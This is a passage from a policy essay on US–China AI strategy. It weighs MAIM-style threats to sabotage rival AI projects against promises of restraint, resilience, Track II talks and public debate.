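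This last argument does not account for how the threat changes what Washington can infer from the response. Suppose Washington is 85 per cent confident that Beijing only wants security. Without a threat, the chance of China burying its data centres might be 10 per cent if it only wanted security and 60 per cent if it were aggressive. If satellite pictures then showed China burying them, Washington's confidence should fall to 49 per cent. After a public American threat to destroy data centres, those chances might rise to 70 and 90 per cent, because almost any government would want protection. The same pictures should then lower Washington's confidence only to 82 per cent. An official who still took them as proof of aggression would be alarmed by a reaction that Washington had provoked.

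Secrecy raises the same difficulty. The AI Frontiers article predicts that states will tighten counter-espionage and perhaps spread false information that understates their progress, which it describes as rational for any country trying to avoid sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney set out a similar strategy for the United States as an alternative to MAIM. The country would fortify its data centres, make its progress hard for China to judge and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but note that it would leave a decisive American victory possible. Announcing the strategy would therefore confirm China's fear of such a victory, and that fear gives China a reason to attack.

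The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a state that seeks total dominance is the one coercing others. They expect international norms to shift as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a government has to respond to a threat under the norms of the time, and today most people see training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney think a public threat could make it harder to reach a settlement, even one that would benefit both sides, because opponents could portray settling as giving in to blackmail.

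The strongest argument for MAIM is that voluntary limits would be hard to enforce without some threat behind them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary governments would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They expect deterrence to give states a reason to build inspection systems. Delaney agrees that a lasting balance would depend on verification, since a government unsure of its rival's compliance would be tempted to break out first. But the threat of attack also gives governments a reason to keep inspectors out.

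### Promising not to use the lead

A threat also needs a promise, because a state has no reason to stop its project if it expects the same treatment either way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine one such promise, a US commitment not to threaten the survival of other states even if AI made that easy. They criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust a rival that has superintelligence, without considering whether the rival could build that trust.

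In the hardest case, everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Making a sacrifice in advance would then be a poor signal of restraint, because the government with the worst intentions would sacrifice the most. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government that avoided the war would gain another 500 by dominating its rivals. A restrained government would give up at most 20 to reassure China and avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 520. The aggressive government would therefore gain by matching any sacrifice the restrained one was willing to make.

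A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because it falls only on a government that attacks. But it would have to outweigh the gain from domination, and ordinary political penalties are small by comparison. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries might have no way to punish a state that powerful. China would also have to trust future presidents to keep the promise, and perhaps the current one after years of growing power.

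Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many measures, and the stronger ones depend on technology or political concessions that do not yet exist:

| Measure | How it might reassure China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | American models would refuse to help overpower another state | Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and China could not easily check |
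| Build limits into AI chips | American models would lack the most threatening abilities | The technology may take years, and a model that is good at research could still help invent weapons |
| Give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | A president would face more opposition to breaking the promise | An AI attack might fall outside the legal definition of war |
| Keep many American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked | A dominant United States might take them back by force |
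| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The United States could not use them to strike first | Either side might fool the sensors, and the United States would have other weapons |
| Make important American systems shut down after an American first strike | The attack would trigger its own punishment | A rival might fake the trigger |

Patell and Guest consider the last three highly speculative and think the United States very unlikely to accept such limits today.

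Even weak assurances of restraint might be enough to prevent war when it is uncertain whether the leading state will gain the power to dominate. In one model, a state that fears domination refrains from preventive war as long as p ≤ c/V, where p is the chance that the leader turns aggressive, c is the loss from war and V is the loss from being dominated. If China would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it holds back only while it puts the chance of American aggression at 20 per cent or less. This assumes that the United States will definitely get the power to dominate. If China sees only a 30 per cent chance of that, it would hold back even if it thought there was a 67 per cent chance that Washington would abuse such power.

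The calculation also shows how public writing could undermine a promise of restraint. Suppose American essays and demonstrations convinced China that the chance of a decisive American lead was 80 per cent instead of 30. China could then tolerate only a 25 per cent chance of American aggression, even though American intentions had not changed. An administration that advertised a coming decisive advantage and promised restraint in the same speech might lose more trust than it gained.

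Some of the proposed measures could do similar damage. Patell and Guest suggest stricter oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes and a public pledge to use AI-derived weapons from those programmes only in response to aggression. They warn that these measures could imply that such weapons are on the way. Revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might have the same effect. They still expect such measures to do more good than harm, because a new rule is only weak evidence that the United States is close to a decisive advantage.

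Delaney doubts that anything Washington says or does beforehand could bind it afterwards, though he thinks such commitments might help a little. He adds that a smaller penalty than expected may be enough to make the promise credible, because a state that was almost certain to win could still be badly harmed by winning, for example if a few Chinese nuclear weapons survived or if fighting diverted resources from rapid economic growth. Patell and Guest argue for restraint mainly on the grounds of American self-interest, since even a war that the United States won would probably be extremely damaging to it.

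### Making an attack less worthwhile

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would make this official doctrine. He concedes that neither country trusts the other enough for promises alone to work. He would back the commitments with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, most importantly, resilience, by which he means the ability to absorb an attack or accident and carry on.

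Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on forces that could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to keep its AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because it works by stopping a rival's AI project. This answers the objection that the nuclear analogy is inexact, but not Mazarr's worry that each side would always have a reason to attack first.

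Mazarr's alternative assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. Governments would then have time to catch up and less reason to panic. An abrupt jump would undermine the proposal, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI conducting its own research could cause one. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. He thought in early 2026 that neither government expected a sudden, decisive shift, which is a reason to be careful about announcing that one is coming.

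In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win a race or slow AI down. It assumes that a state which expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to use force to prevent it.

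This strategy has an advantage over MAIM because a government can announce it without threatening anyone. If an American official said that the United States would withstand a Chinese breakthrough, Chinese leaders would learn that Washington saw less need to attack them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries gain an advantage by limiting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. American officials could also say this without alarming Beijing, and China could pursue the same advantage without making the United States less safe.

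Resilience can still be ambiguous. A country that hides its data centres may be protecting itself, or it may be preparing to build superintelligence where nobody can interfere. Weapons that counter a rival's AI-enabled forces raise the same suspicion as missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily fortified race would make panic more likely.

Mazarr's proposal has the same tension, because he recommends both transparency about American policy and hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. The two can coexist up to a point. Cold War treaties limited the number of missile submarines without requiring either side to reveal where they were on patrol. States could similarly declare how much computing power they have and keep some locations secret, although inspectors who cannot visit a data centre will find it harder to learn what it is being used for.

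Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits that advocates expect from racing, at much lower risk. Unusually, they give every government the same advice, to stay out of a race that is not in its own interest. A Chinese reader who was convinced would have less reason to race, and would also have less reason to fear American officials if they seemed convinced too. But readers would probably pay more attention to what Washington was building than to the paper, and the argument would look insincere if the United States raced anyway.

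The deterrence they allow for would also need careful wording. A warning that applied only to China would look like an attempt to preserve the American lead, while a limit on both countries would at least make the warning consistent with cooperation. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own projects in return for an American slowdown.

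### Who should say it, and where

A government can adopt a threat or promise as its own only through official doctrine. Rivals can then hold it to its words, and lower-level officials know what their leaders have ruled out. Being held to its words is also a danger under MAIM. A president who had publicly drawn a red line at intelligence recursion would suffer politically for ignoring reports that China had crossed it, even if the reports were doubtful. A promise not to attack is less risky in this way, because keeping it does not start a war.

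Open research can test such a policy before any government adopts it, as happened with MAIM. Within about six months of its publication, critics had questioned its red lines, the monitoring it required and the effectiveness of sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja had explained their position on each. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, hope to turn polarised arguments of this sort into concrete strategies. Experts can also challenge assumptions that make conflict look inevitable. For example, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) cautioned against describing competition with China as a simple race.

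The usual objection is that foreign readers may never see a rebuttal of the argument, or may not believe it. In 2006, Russian officials suspected that an academic article was officially sponsored. Authors can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by putting the strongest objections in the same text as the proposal, preferably in the summary. Stokes put his doubts about the race in his summary, and most headlines still left them out.

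The case for public debate is particularly strong in a democracy because sabotage could begin a war before voters or most of their representatives knew about it. American presidents must normally report covert action to the intelligence committees of Congress, but in extraordinary circumstances they can tell only a small group of congressional leaders. Patell and Guest warn that the exceptions could keep the rest of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Even some proposed reforms might not cover an AI attack. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a software attack might last an hour and put no soldier in danger.

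Voters cannot judge whether their country should be willing to attack a rival's AI projects if they do not know that officials are considering it. Governments can debate that question openly while keeping targets and other operational details secret, and Congress can supervise those details in closed sessions, as someone who favours discretion might suggest.

Public discussion also gives governments time to think. Wildeford and Delaney want this analysis done while things are relatively quiet, because leaders will find it much harder during a crisis. Early warning may, however, suggest an attack to officials who had not considered one, and the size of that risk depends on how many such officials there are. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that security agencies in both countries already understand the stakes, silence would mainly keep the argument from citizens and outside critics.

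Discussion between American and Chinese experts avoids some of the misunderstandings that publication causes. In Track II talks, people without official authority meet privately and often report to their governments. A Chinese participant could ask whether an American proposal had any support in the White House, and an American could ask why a data centre was being built underground. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article recommends both Track II and official talks to clarify red lines. Patell and Guest add that regular diplomacy could show the United States whether China believed its assurances and give China repeated evidence about whether American aims were changing.

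Private talks cannot replace public commitments. Assurances are easy to give in private, participants may not know their own government's secret plans, and a change of leadership can make their impressions worthless. Secrecy also prevents citizens from correcting mistakes. The talks are most useful for finding out which statements would reassure or alarm the other side before a government makes them publicly.

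Classified exercises let officials test an attack without announcing an interest in one. Delaney includes contingency war plans among the policies that supporters of MAIM might want, so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop a rival's project have better options. Officials could also learn from an exercise that every option would fail. But agencies that rehearse only attacks will give leaders more detailed plans for attacking than for negotiating, and in a crisis leaders may take the more detailed plan more seriously. Teams should therefore have to prepare an offer to the rival in as much detail as the attack.

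If an exercise finds that sabotage would probably fail, the government could publish that conclusion without revealing its methods and give the rival one less reason for fear. If the exercise finds that sabotage would work, publishing the result would alarm the rival and might help its engineers repair the weakness, but keeping it secret could leave leaders with a confident estimate that nobody had challenged. Experts with security clearances but no connection to the agency that planned the attack could check the estimate while keeping it secret.
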